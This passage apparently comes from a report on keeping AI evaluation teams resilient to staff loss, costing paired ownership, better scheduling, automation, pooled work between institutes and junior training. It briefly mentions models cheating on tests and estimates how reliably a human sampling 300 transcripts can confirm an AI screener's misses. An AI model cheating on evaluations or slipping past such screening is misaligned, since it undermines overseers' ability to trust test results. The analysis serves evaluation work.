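No AI team appears to have published results from before and after it adopted any of these measures. The software has more indirect support than the others, from Starace's experiment with UK AISI's framework. Written protocols go out of date when the scaffolds they describe change. Stored transcripts need protection because they may contain details of attacks that still work. Re-running an old test only checks whether a newcomer can match the old score, which may have been too low.

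Paired ownership is the easiest measure to cost. In the earlier example of ten test systems, training a third person on each system cut the yearly chance of losing every expert on at least one system from 48% to about 15%. If the third person spent a day a month on each system, the team would use 120 working days a year, which is a little over half a post and costs about $250,000 at IFP's price. To get the same protection by retaining staff instead, the team would have to cut turnover from 25% to about 13%. The 15% bonus would cost three times as much and might not reduce turnover that far. However, a day a month may be too little to learn a difficult system, and training a third person does not recover the output lost when someone leaves.

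### Needing fewer people

A team can also protect itself by needing fewer people. The FAA thinks it could meet its staffing target for air traffic controllers largely through better scheduling. Controllers spend about four hours of an eight-hour shift directing traffic, and the agency still draws up their schedules by hand. It estimates that five hours would be enough to close the gap. In fiscal 2025 it spent $259 million on controllers' overtime, about 21 times the cost of its retention bonus, and it says that chronic overtime causes burnout and departures. The gain from better scheduling is only a forecast, and controllers might find five hours tiring too. An AI evaluator could similarly count how many hours its specialists spend testing, and how many they spend waiting for access or repairing sandboxes that an ordinary engineer could fix.

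Automation saves more labour, and evaluators already rely on it to search transcripts and attack models. It also changes which skills they need. The people MATS interviewed said that experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. These are impressions from people who manage engineers, but they are consistent with the trouble Wijk and colleagues had with their AI agents' mistakes.

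Checking an automated result also takes more work than it may seem. If an AI system screens 10,000 transcripts for cheating, a person can check a random sample of 300 that it passed, which takes 15 working days at 20 transcripts a day. If she finds no missed cases, she can be 95% confident that the true rate of missed cases is below about 1%, which still allows up to about 100. This assumes that she recognises every case she reads. If she would spot only 70% of them, the limit rises to about 1.4%, or about 140 cases. A less skilled reader would also report no missed cases, so the result does not show how skilled the reader was.

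Pooling work between institutes could spread rare expertise further. One institute could maintain the biological tests and another the cyber tests, and each could run both. Institutes shared tasks and divided languages between them in the joint exercises described earlier, but the published results cover methods and agreement between graders, not staff time saved. As with a shared contractor, one mistake can affect every partner. A partner can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its skill, as CAISSI's halt to publication suggests. An institute that relied on a partner's biologists instead of its own would need at least one person who could tell whether the partner's test still worked.

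Automation may also make it harder to train new testers. The people MATS interviewed expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with good research judgement. Testers have mostly gained that judgement by doing routine work first. An evaluation organisation that stopped hiring beginners could end up short of mid-level staff, as the Pentagon's red teams did, even if nobody resigned. It could give beginners a share of the transcripts to read by hand, even when software has already read them, and compare their marks with an expert's. This would be slower than relying on software alone, but it would check the software's work and train beginners to do such checks in future.
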